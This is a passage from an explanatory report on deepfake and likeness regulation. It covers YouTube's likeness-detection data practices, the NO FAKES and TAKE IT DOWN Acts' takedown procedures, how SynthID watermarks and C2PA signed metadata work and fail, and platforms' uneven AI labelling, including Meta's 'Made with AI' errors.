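The reply is fair about identification and storage. YouTube shouldn't keep a face template of a bystander in a wedding video, and it won't learn her name. But its software still has to analyse her face to check whether she is enrolled, and she never agreed to that. If her face falsely matches an enrolled person's, the video may also appear in that stranger's review queue.

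YouTube relies on consent to process enrolled people's data and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else's. Under European data protection law, legitimate interests allow a company to use personal data without consent if the person's interests don't outweigh the company's. The same law has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. YouTube's legal position in Europe may therefore depend on whether regulators accept that scanning a face and finding no match doesn't count as identifying the person.

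People who enroll give up more data, and in December 2025 experts told CNBC that the terms for its use were too loose. The sign-up form referred to Google's privacy policy, which lets Google use public content, including biometric information, to train AI models. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data, and that it used data from this tool only to verify identities and run the tool. It said it would consider clearer wording but wouldn't change the policy.

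The heads of Vermillio and Loti, two companies that monitor likenesses for clients, said they wouldn't currently recommend that any client enrol in YouTube's free tool. Their companies compete with it, so their advice deserves some scepticism. But Loti's Luke Arrigoni raised a reasonable concern that storing a person's name together with their facial data could help someone make a more convincing fake.

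YouTube's help page now describes a separate, optional checkbox that lets the company use face and voice templates to improve its likeness detection models. YouTube also says it won't use enrolment data to train Google's generative models without consent. It keeps the selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signs in, and deletes them if the person turns the tool off. It therefore keeps the data indefinitely for anyone who continues to sign in and leaves the tool on.

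## United States takedown law for AI replicas

YouTube decides likeness claims under privacy rules that it wrote and can change, but American law is starting to give platforms less choice. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The proposed NO FAKES Act would cover almost any realistic replica of a face or voice, and takes much of its procedure from section 512. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September and again on 17 November.

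### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the version of 20 May 2026 (S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House) as the bill's fourth in about three years. The Judiciary Committee then amended it. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) shows the May text struck out, followed by the text the committee reported on 24 June.

Under the June text, everyone, famous or not, would have a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A replica must be "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. It can show something the person never did, or be a real recording altered so much that its fundamental character changes. A documentary-maker who uses AI to remove traffic noise from a genuine interview would probably not have made a replica.

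People could not sell this right while alive, but they could license it for up to ten years at a time. After death it would pass to their heirs for ten years, and the heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, as long as they kept making authorised public use of the likeness. The June text makes renewal easy for musicians' estates, because an old recording still on sale counts as use. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his estate could send takedown notices until 2047 if it registered in time.

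The right has several exceptions. A replica may appear in genuine news, public affairs or sports coverage if it is relevant to the subject. Documentaries and biographical works may use replicas, with some fictionalisation, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. The right also excludes commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and advertisements for any of these works. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Libraries and archives open to the public are exempt, and so are accredited nonprofit schools and universities when they aren't seeking a commercial advantage.

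This list of exclusions is generous, and it should protect a comedian who posts a realistic AI video of a senator endorsing the senator's opponent. But the satire has to be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and the bill defines neither phrase. Fair-use rulings are still hard to predict even though American courts have been making them since the nineteenth century, and courts would have no case law on these exclusions to start from.

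Accidental lookalikes get less protection. A person who publishes an AI-made character that happens to resemble someone has a defence only if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the real person either is not publicly known or has a likeness with no commercial value. An invented character who looks like a famous actress would therefore not qualify. The woman who resembles an enrolled actress and posts her own avatar on YouTube has a better argument, since the avatar is a replica of herself and she authorised it, but she would still have to persuade someone of that after the video had been taken down.

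### From notice to restoration

The removal procedure resembles section 512 closely enough that the two can be compared stage by stage.

| Stage | Section 512 (copyright) | NO FAKES Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Physical or electronic signature; good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised; authority to act for the owner declared under penalty of perjury | Physical or electronic signature; good-faith belief that the material is an unauthorised replica and that no listed exclusion applies; perjury declaration only from someone acting for the right holder |
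| Removal | Expeditiously | As soon as "technologically and practically feasible" |
| Counter-notice | Physical or electronic signature; good-faith belief in a mistake declared under penalty of perjury; contact details; consent to a federal court's jurisdiction | The same, except that a notary must witness a physical signature in person, and the uploader must explain the defence briefly |
| Restoration | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues | No sooner than 14 days, if the platform "opts to replace" the material and nobody sues |
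| Staydown | None | Later uploads that match the removed material's fingerprint |
| False notice or counter-notice | Actual damages and legal fees, if the sender knew | At least $25,000, if the sender knew or failed to consider the issues in good faith |

Only the person contesting a takedown notice needs a notary. An aide to the senator could sign a notice electronically and send it within minutes. To contest it, the comedian would have to print a form, sign it in front of a notary, and disclose her address, telephone number and email to the senator's office. The notary has to be there in person, so online notarisation would not qualify. For most Americans this means an errand and a small fee, but it is a more serious obstacle for someone who lives abroad or posts anonymously.

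Checking who sends a counter-notice makes some sense, since people do send false ones. But impostors also send takedown notices, as Nicholas Minor did in Bungie's name. The bill doesn't require the sender of a notice to provide identification, and a sender who claims to be the person depicted doesn't have to make the declaration under penalty of perjury that an agent does. YouTube's system is stricter because it checks people's identity before they can enrol.

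The bill's minimum waiting period is in practice no longer than section 512's ten business days, which normally take two weeks. But the bill sets no deadline for restoring the video, and it lets the platform leave the video down even after a valid counter-notice that nobody contests. Unlike the bill, section 512 gives hosts some incentive to restore the video, because a host that ignores a valid counter-notice loses its statutory protection against a suit by the uploader over the removal.

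The practical effect of this change is less clear, because YouTube already rejects most copyright counter-notices and platforms' terms of service usually let them remove whatever they like. The delay may matter more. If the comedian posts her video ten days before an election and the senator's office sends a notice the same day, even the fastest restoration would come after the vote.

### What staydown would block

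A platform that hosts mainly user uploads would have to remove both the video named in the notice and later uploads that match the video's "digital fingerprint".

The bill defines a fingerprint as unique to a specific piece of material, so that it is "effectively certain" not to match a different piece. Face matching can't meet that standard. A platform therefore wouldn't have to search for every video of the senator, and a second comedian's new sketch would be unaffected. This avoids the worst potential result of a staydown rule, a permanent search for a person's face after a single complaint.

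The platform chooses the technique. It could use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact bytes that practically never matches the code of a different file, but anyone could get past it by trimming a second from the video or saving it again at a lower quality. A more tolerant fingerprint would catch these copies but can produce false matches. Content ID, for example, mistook one pianist's recording of Bach for another's. A cautious lawyer would probably choose the hash, while a record label would want the tolerant fingerprint.

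Staydown also applies only to files uploaded after the platform has processed the notice, so the person depicted has to identify every copy already online.

Matching doesn't depend on context. In one case the bill's sponsors cite, prosecutors charged a high school athletic director in the Baltimore area with using AI to fake a recording of the school's principal making racist remarks. Suppose the principal sends a notice and a platform removes the clip. A local television station then uploads the same audio file with a headline saying it is fake. The news exclusion makes this use lawful, but the platform must still remove later matches to keep its safe harbour, because that condition has no news exception. If the station instead includes the clip in a four-minute report with narration and interviews, the file is different and its hash won't match, though a tolerant fingerprint might.

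It is unclear how the station would get its upload back. The bill describes a counter-notice as an answer to a notice, and nobody sent a notice about the station's upload. A court would probably let the station send a counter-notice anyway. The bill also doesn't expressly provide for lifting the block when the original notice turns out to be wrong, so a licensed replica could return to one channel while the platform keeps removing it from others.

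### The platform's choice when a video may be satire

Suppose a platform receives the senator's notice and its reviewer thinks the video is satire. If the platform removes the video, it owes the senator nothing. If it refuses and a court later decides that the satire exclusion doesn't apply, the platform owes her at least $25,000 for the video, plus her legal fees.

If the video earns the platform $3, keeping it makes financial sense only when the chance of losing such a case is below 3 / 25,000, or about one in 8,300, and few reviewers could be that sure. This calculation leaves out the value of a reputation for standing by satirists, which would favor keeping the video, and the platform's own legal costs, which would favor removing it.

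Under the bill, a platform that wrongly refuses a takedown notice owes only actual damages if it had an "objectively reasonable belief" that the material wasn't a digital replica. It could therefore refuse a notice about a crude cartoon, or about genuine but embarrassing footage that a politician calls a deepfake, at much lower risk. This rule is valuable because false claims of "deepfake" may become a common way to attack real recordings.

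But the rule doesn't cover a reasonable belief that a replica is satire, news or licensed. The comedian's video is plainly a replica, so the platform can only justify keeping it by arguing that an exclusion applies. If it's wrong, the full $25,000 applies, however reasonable its view was.

A platform that hasn't made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure faces much greater liability, at $5,000 for each unauthorised display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. Refusing one notice after careful consideration shouldn't put a platform in that category. But because the procedure consists of removing material on notice, a lawyer advising the platform would have to mention that it might.

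The comedian also has reasons to take the video down. An individual who removes a replica promptly after learning that it is unauthorised isn't liable. If she keeps it up and loses in court, she owes at least $5,000 plus the senator's legal fees, and even if she wins, she recovers her own fees only if the court finds that the senator sued in bad faith. Labelling the video as AI-generated isn't a defence, though a label could help a documentary-maker show that nobody would mistake a replica for real footage.

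The senator could also find out who the comedian is. With a copy of her notice and a sworn declaration of purpose, she could get a court clerk to issue a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. No judge would weigh the merits first. Like the copyright subpoena, which didn't help Bungie against Minor, this one can't be used to identify the sender of a false notice.

### Penalties for false notices

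The NO FAKES Act would make false notices easier to punish than section 512(f) does, because the victim would have to prove less and could recover more.

The sender of a notice must state a good-faith belief that none of the listed exclusions applies. If the sender never considered the exclusions in good faith, the bill treats the statement as a knowing misrepresentation. In *Lenz*, the Ninth Circuit read a duty to consider fair use into the copyright statute. This bill makes the duty to consider exclusions explicit and sets a minimum penalty of $25,000 per notice. A company whose software sends 1,000 notices without anyone considering the exclusions could owe $25 million. Senders of bulk notices would presumably want to know beforehand whether software can consider an exclusion such as satire in good faith.

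The $25,000 minimum would make some small cases worth bringing. Suppose a false notice costs a creator $100 in advertising income and she spends $15,000 on a lawyer. The award would leave her about $10,000 ahead, whereas in a copyright case she could at best break even. If the lawyer costs $40,000, the minimum would not cover her costs, and she would need the bill's alternative measure, actual damages plus legal fees. But that clause covers the fees of the "recipient of a notification", which literally means the platform, so a court might not include hers.

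Platforms could sue as well. This may matter more than the creators' right, since YouTube was the one that pursued Christopher Brady.

But the standard is still subjective. A sender who considers the satire exclusion for a minute and sincerely decides it doesn't apply hasn't misrepresented anything, even if any court would disagree. The Channel 781 decision suggests that very little consideration might be enough. So an aide who honestly believes that mocking the senator can't be in the public interest would probably owe nothing.

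The same penalty applies to false counter-notices, and $25,000 is five times the minimum an individual would owe for posting one unauthorised replica. A comedian who files a counter-notice in good faith runs little risk, because the explanation she has to include is evidence that she considered the exclusion. But she may not realise this when she reads a form that mentions perjury and $25,000, and people already give up on copyright disputes that carry smaller risks.

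### Performers, labels and platforms in favour

The bill's supporters want to close a gap in copyright law, which protects a recording and a composition but not the sound of a singer's voice. A song with new words, a new tune and a cloned voice may infringe no copyright. "Heart on My Sleeve", a song made with AI replicas of Drake and The Weeknd, drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming platforms removed it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. People who aren't famous have even less to rely on. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, who introduced the bill with Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, says it would protect both Tom Hanks and "an 8th grader in Wilmington".

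The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the three major record groups back the bill. The National Association of Voice Actors describes its members' voices as their livelihoods, and their argument is hard to rebut because cheap clones compete directly with them for work. The sponsors say they added the counter-notice in the 2026 version to protect free speech, so critics of earlier drafts have had some effect.

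Many companies support the bill, and many of them would gain something specific from it. YouTube's Leslie Miller called the protection of people's likeness "foundational to responsible AI". YouTube has already built the kind of system the bill would require, and under the bill, using a removal tool voluntarily doesn't by itself give a platform knowledge of a violation. OpenAI also endorsed the bill, which wouldn't make the maker of a general video generator liable for what users do with it unless the maker designs or markets the product mainly to copy particular people without permission. Vermillio would have a larger market for its likeness monitoring. These interests don't make the supporters wrong, but their support is better evidence of how well the bill suits their businesses than of how it would treat a comedian.

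The music-streaming companies are cooler. Spotify said that "there is still work to do", and their trade group, DIMA, mentioned unresolved issues.

RIAA, the record industry's trade body, also cites a poll in which 92% of Americans were concerned about AI deepfakes. That figure is plausible, but people who are concerned about deepfakes may not favour this notice procedure. In support of the bill, RIAA quotes a statement calling for clear exceptions for parody and news, and for Congress to prevent people from abusing such a framework "to stifle free speech online". The bill's supporters and opponents apparently agree on that aim but disagree about whether the text achieves it.

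### The free-speech objections

EFF has opposed the bill throughout. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) objects that it would add another layer of censorship to existing takedown systems instead of addressing the privacy harms that replicas cause. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress, and reports that EFF signed a letter asking the committee not to advance it in its current form. The technology trade association CCIA, the libertarian Cato Institute and the free-speech group FIRE also oppose the bill.

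The copyright record supports much of EFF's argument, and the bill would keep the structure that produced that record while making it harder to object to takedowns. But EFF gives little weight to the bill's narrow definition of a fingerprint and to its new penalties, which are stronger than any in section 512.

EFF also objects that the bill doesn't sufficiently limit the licences a studio or label could obtain to a performer's likeness, Complete Music Update reports. The bill requires a signed agreement, a reasonably specific description of the uses and a term of no more than ten years, but a union contract that covers digital replicas can replace all three requirements. A replica made under a licence can also stay in use, on the licence's terms, after the licence expires. A singer who signs a ten-year licence with her first label at 19 could therefore be 29 before she regains control, and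 recordings with her cloned voice could remain on sale after that. Her label could also send takedown notices and sue in its own name, because the bill extends both powers to companies with exclusive recording contracts.

NO FAKES would bring less uniformity than Blackburn suggests in arguing for it. ArcaMax quotes her as saying that America needs "one set of rules for AI" and that the bill is a critical part of them. The bill would override new state laws on replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve state claims that existed on 2 January 2025 and state laws of any date on sexual or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, a model for the bill, would survive.

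### Two objections on the Senate floor

The committee voted unanimously for the bill on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Cruz voted for it but was one of three Republicans who raised free-speech concerns at the meeting. He asked in particular whether the bill protected parody well enough.

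On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected on the floor, and Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's account, reports that he was worried about the bill's effect on satire from sites like The Onion and on AI images like those President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill was a tool against scams and posed no threat to free speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

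Cruz told Blackburn, "I am happy to work with you", but he objected again on 17 November. The bill could still pass with his agreement, through an ordinary vote that takes up time on the Senate floor, or as part of a larger bill. Blackburn has been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine it with children's online safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

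Cruz's worry about The Onion is reasonable, because the site's editors would have to rely on an untested exclusion and on platforms with little reason to back them. But the dispute is also over who writes the country's AI rules. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and the two senators have been at odds since a deal to block state AI laws collapsed in 2025. Even if a clearer satire clause satisfied his stated objection, the bill might still not pass.

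### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed and which protects uploaders less than the bill he is blocking. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires social media and similar sites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. It covers both real and AI-made images. Meta and Snapchat supported it, according to a TIME article quoted on Capitol Releases.

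Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to set up their removal process. At a hearing on NO FAKES on 21 May, Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had led the Act with Cruz, said it "does set some track" (Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*).

A request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the person didn't consent, but not a declaration under penalty of perjury. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. That duty is narrower than the staydown rule in NO FAKES because it doesn't expressly cover future uploads and applies only to identical copies, which excludes cropped ones.

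The Act gives the person who posted the image no way to file a counter-notice and no right to have the image restored. It protects a platform from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material was lawful. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from a platform that fails to remove images as required, but the Act creates no penalty for a false request. A platform that doubts a request therefore has a strong financial incentive to grant it.

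The removal rule is also broader than the criminal provisions. For images of adults, the criminal provisions exclude matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. The removal provisions don't repeat these limits. If a newspaper posts a photograph of a naked protest on social media, one of the protesters might be able to have it removed, even though publishing it wasn't a crime.

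#### Why faster removal makes sense here

Groups that represent victims have good reason to accept these risks, because copyright law is a poor tool for their purposes. The anti-violence organisation RAINN and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation both backed the Act, and both also endorse NO FAKES. A woman whose former partner photographed her usually doesn't own the copyright in the picture, and someone whose face appears on an AI-generated body doesn't own the resulting image. Even where section 512 applies, the former partner could send a counter-notice, and the picture would go back online unless she sued him in federal court within about two weeks.

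Delay also does lasting damage, because anyone who sees an image can save a copy. If 500 people see it each day, 1,000 will have seen it after two days and 7,000 after two weeks.

A platform that is unsure whether a removal request is valid can compare the expected harm of removing the image with that of leaving it up. Suppose the request has probability *p* of being valid, and leaving up a real victim's image is *k* times as harmful as removing a lawful one. Removal does less expected harm when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + *k*). If *k* is 20, the platform should remove the image whenever the request has more than about a 5% chance of being valid. If the two errors are equally harmful, as they might be with a politician's complaint about a satirical video, the threshold is 50%.

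Someone can therefore consistently favour quick removal of intimate images and more care with everything else, so Cruz's two positions are less contradictory than they look. The value of *k* is a moral judgement, however, and the calculation treats each request separately, so it leaves out the extra false requests that people may send once they learn that platforms grant nearly all of them.

That last risk has divided the Act's natural supporters. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned against non-consensual intimate images for more than a decade, welcomed the criminal penalties but had serious reservations about the removal provisions. It thought they could be misused and might not help victims much, partly because false complaints could swamp real ones.

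The Act's first six months can't settle the disagreement. Platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse or how quickly they act. Because the Act has no counter-notice process, wrong removals leave even less of a record than they do under section 512. A fall in complaints about slow platforms would be good evidence that victims are getting help. To learn how many lawful images platforms have also removed, someone would have to check a sample of granted requests, which means looking at pictures that most of the people in them want nobody to see.

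## Watermarks, signed metadata and AI labels

Takedown laws only help after someone has seen a replica and objected to it. Marks and labels could help sooner, by showing viewers that a picture is AI-made before they believe it. The marks have become quite good, and in Google's tests its watermark survived almost every ordinary edit, but platforms use them poorly. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-made files to four large platforms in September 2026. Nearly all the files carried readable marks, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. In the best-documented case of wrong labels, in 2024, Meta drew the wrong conclusion from accurate marks and labelled real photographs as AI-made.

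### How SynthID marks a picture and reads the mark

When someone asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for a picture, an image model generates it. A second neural network, the encoder, then makes tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that depends on the picture. Google calls this watermark SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) reports that Google had put it on more than ten billion images and video frames. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, one detector can serve all of Google's image models, including future ones.

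Engineers train the encoder together with a decoder, the network that detects the mark. They show the decoder marked and unmarked pictures, each after a random edit such as a crop, a rotation or heavy compression, and adjust both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes. Formally, they choose an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* to minimise the average error of *g* on *t*(*f*(*x*)) and *t*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*. Here *x* is a picture, *t* is a random edit, *d* measures how different two pictures look, and *ε* is the largest difference that Google will accept. A larger *ε* allows a mark that survives heavier edits, but people may notice it.

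The mark can also carry a short message. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough to record whose generator made it.

To check a picture, the decoder computes a score, and Google has to decide how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues compare the score with those of *n* pictures known to be unmarked:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

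Suppose Google has 9,999 unmarked pictures, and four of them score at least as high as the picture of the flooded street. Then *p* is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. If Google reports a mark whenever *p* is at most 0.1%, it will report one here, and it will wrongly report one in at most about one unmarked picture in 1,000, provided that the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload. A limit of 0.01% would cut the false alarms to a tenth, but Google would then fail to detect the mark on the flooded street. Google can also compare the score with those of marked pictures, so that the detector gives no verdict when the score doesn't clearly belong to either group.

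Google tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of ordinary edit, with the threshold set to allow 0.1% false alarms on the harshest edits. The detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. The best competing watermark's detection rates were 90.62% and 83.37%. SynthID-O's lowest rate was 98.06%, on combinations of harsh edits.

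These are Google's figures for its own product, and the tests covered ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks. According to the paper, perfect security is impossible and the goal is to make attacks difficult and expensive. A platform would also want a stricter threshold, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. A stricter threshold would miss more marks, and 10,000 photographs are too few to measure performance directly at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

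### How C2PA signs a record and checks it

Gemini's pictures also carry a signed record under the C2PA standard. The generator's software writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. It adds a hash of the file and signs the manifest with a private key. Cameras and editing programs can do the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to sign its photographs.

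Anyone can then verify the picture with a validator, a program that checks these records. The validator recomputes the hash to see whether the file has changed. It also checks the signature against the public key in the signer's certificate, and confirms whether an authority on a trust list issued the certificate.

C2PA, an industry coalition whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, keeps that list itself, so it decides which signers the public's software will trust. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), it runs a conformance programme that certifies generators, validators and certificate authorities.

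*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the signed statements are true. Even when they are true, the content can be used to mislead. A real photograph of a flood in 2019 keeps its valid signature when someone posts it as news of a flood in 2026.

The statements can also be false from the start. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, because the standard makes checking for it optional to protect users' privacy.

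Genuine records can also fail validation. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They also found that C2PA's certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't involve examining the source code.

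The team concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Its examples show what can go wrong without measuring how often it does, but they are probably reason enough for a court not to rely on C2PA. The examples matter less for labelling everyday AI pictures, since most people who post one have no reason to forge its record. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in January 2026 but none in the next version, in April.

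### What each result proves

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The file very probably carries this company's mark | The detector found no mark of this kind |
| Signed metadata | Someone with the signer's key vouched for these statements, and nobody has changed them since | The file has no valid record, perhaps because a platform removed it |
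| AI classifier | The file resembles AI-made examples from the training data | The file doesn't resemble those examples |

None of the negative results shows that a picture is authentic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". A missing mark is still weak evidence that AI didn't make the picture. If AI made 200 of 1,000 realistic pictures and a platform finds marks on 120 of those 200, then 80 of the remaining 880 pictures are AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that AI made a picture from 20% to 9%. If the platform found only 66 marks, the chance would fall only to 14%. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks, so a missing mark is least informative about pictures meant to deceive.

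Positive results can mislead too. Someone who forged an AI watermark onto genuine footage of a massacre would give its perpetrators apparent proof that the footage was fake. People already make such claims without proof. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, observed in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that people dismissed authentic material as fabricated during recent crises in Iran and Venezuela. As one defence, Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints of everything a generator makes and accepting a watermark only if the picture also matches one of them. Storage costs money, and false matches increase as the database grows, so a company would probably have to delete old fingerprints.

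### Marks that platforms lose or ignore

For their upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street. They got 17 files, 15 of which carried machine-readable signs of AI. They posted the files publicly on 21 September 2026 and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The last column below, from a separate sample of public posts, gives the share of AI labels visible without opening the post's description.

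| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels directly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |

Missing marks explain few of the failures to label AI videos. YouTube didn't label OpenAI's video, although the researchers found a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark in OpenAI's files, and YouTube's parent company owns SynthID. But YouTube did label a Luma video whose only mark was a visible logo, presumably because YouTube's internal detection system recognised the video as AI-made.

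When the researchers downloaded their posts, they found that the platforms had also removed most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files. If someone saves an AI picture from X and reposts it elsewhere, a watermark may therefore be the only signal left, and the next platform may not check for it.

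The comparison is rough because it used one prompt and one account on one day, and the ranking could easily change. Labelling seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads from a different set of generators.

The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts in late August, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 that came from searches on sensitive topics, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With only 43 deepfakes, the true rate for this kind of content could be from about 20% to 48%. It could also be lower, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, and probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the whole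 sample had a median of 160,000 views.

### Classifiers and human work

Classifiers could fill the gap because they don't need a mark. Pinterest already uses them alongside metadata, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). YouTube introduced its internal system in May 2026, and the share of its videos with AI labels then rose sharply, but YouTube hasn't explained how the system works.

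The upload test couldn't show how often platforms put AI labels on human work, because every file in it was AI-generated. In the hand-checked sample, five posts carried a platform's AI label although the researchers found no clear sign of AI after long inspection. The labels may have been wrong, or the posts may have been very good fakes. Measuring how often classifiers wrongly flag human work would require uploading thousands of photographs whose origin the testers could prove, much as the Content ID auditors used music whose legal status they already knew.

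Classifiers have one advantage over likeness detection, because their target is common. Suppose AI made 100,000 of a million realistic uploads, and a classifier finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It makes 80,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 90%. But high precision doesn't help the people who are wrongly flagged, and the errors may fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a photographer with an unusually smooth style.

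Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks and expect detection to get harder as generators improve. They are promoting their own watermark, but the argument is sound, because the makers of generators are trying to remove the differences that classifiers rely on.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label on real photographs

In February 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it, after a case about an edited clip of President Biden. Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label in May when the person posting said they had used AI or when its software found industry-standard signals of AI use in the file.

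Photographers soon found the label on real pictures. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reported on Peter Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji, which he acknowledged editing with a generative AI tool. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on his picture of a basketball game. According to The Verge's *Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as ‘Made by AI’*, he tried to remove the label but couldn't.

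PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024) found what triggers the label by testing one editing tool at a time. The writer used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust from a beach photograph shot on 35mm film, and Instagram labelled the whole picture "Made with AI". Removing the speck with an older Photoshop tool would have given an identical result and no label. The writer also deleted a lamppost from another photograph with Lightroom's Generative Remove, which used the same Adobe AI, and Instagram added no label.

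Generative Fill added a C2PA record that named Adobe's AI, while Generative Remove, then in early access, didn't. The record on the beach photograph correctly showed that AI had edited the file, but Meta took it to mean that AI had made the photograph. Content ID makes a similar mistake when it correctly identifies a Bach suite but lets a company that doesn't own the recording claim it.

Adobe argued that platforms should describe a picture as made with AI only if AI generated all of it. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarises Meta's own account, explains that Meta had found that minor edits were triggering the label and surprising creators. The new wording was vaguer, so it was less often false, but PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI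 Content, Again* (2024) notes that Meta hadn't changed which pictures got the label.

The more useful change came in September, when Meta moved the notice for pictures that people had only edited with AI into a menu and kept the visible label for pictures that AI had generated. The next month, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, people saw the label on more than 330 million pieces of content on Instagram alone. Meta gave no figure for errors, but an error rate of only 1% would mean more than 3.3 million pieces were wrongly labeled.

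Meta was also missing a great deal of AI content. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings in Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board learned that Meta could automatically label only still images, and depended on uploaders to declare AI in video and audio. It ruled that Meta should have added its "High Risk AI" label, which only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply. Meta has apparently improved since then, because Instagram automatically labelled six of the eight videos in the September 2026 test.

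Real photographs were getting AI labels again by that time. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) relays users' complaints that removing a background in the design program Canva had triggered the label, while AI-made images went unlabeled. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) describes the same two problems. Both articles summarize complaints, so the number of photographs affected could be a few dozen or many thousands.

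The label now matters more to creators. On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content and stop recommending accounts to new audiences if they repeatedly post it (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Minor edits don't need a label. Under the new rule, the photographer embarrassed by a wrong label in 2024 can lose much of her audience if her work is wrongly detected as AI-generated.

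### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

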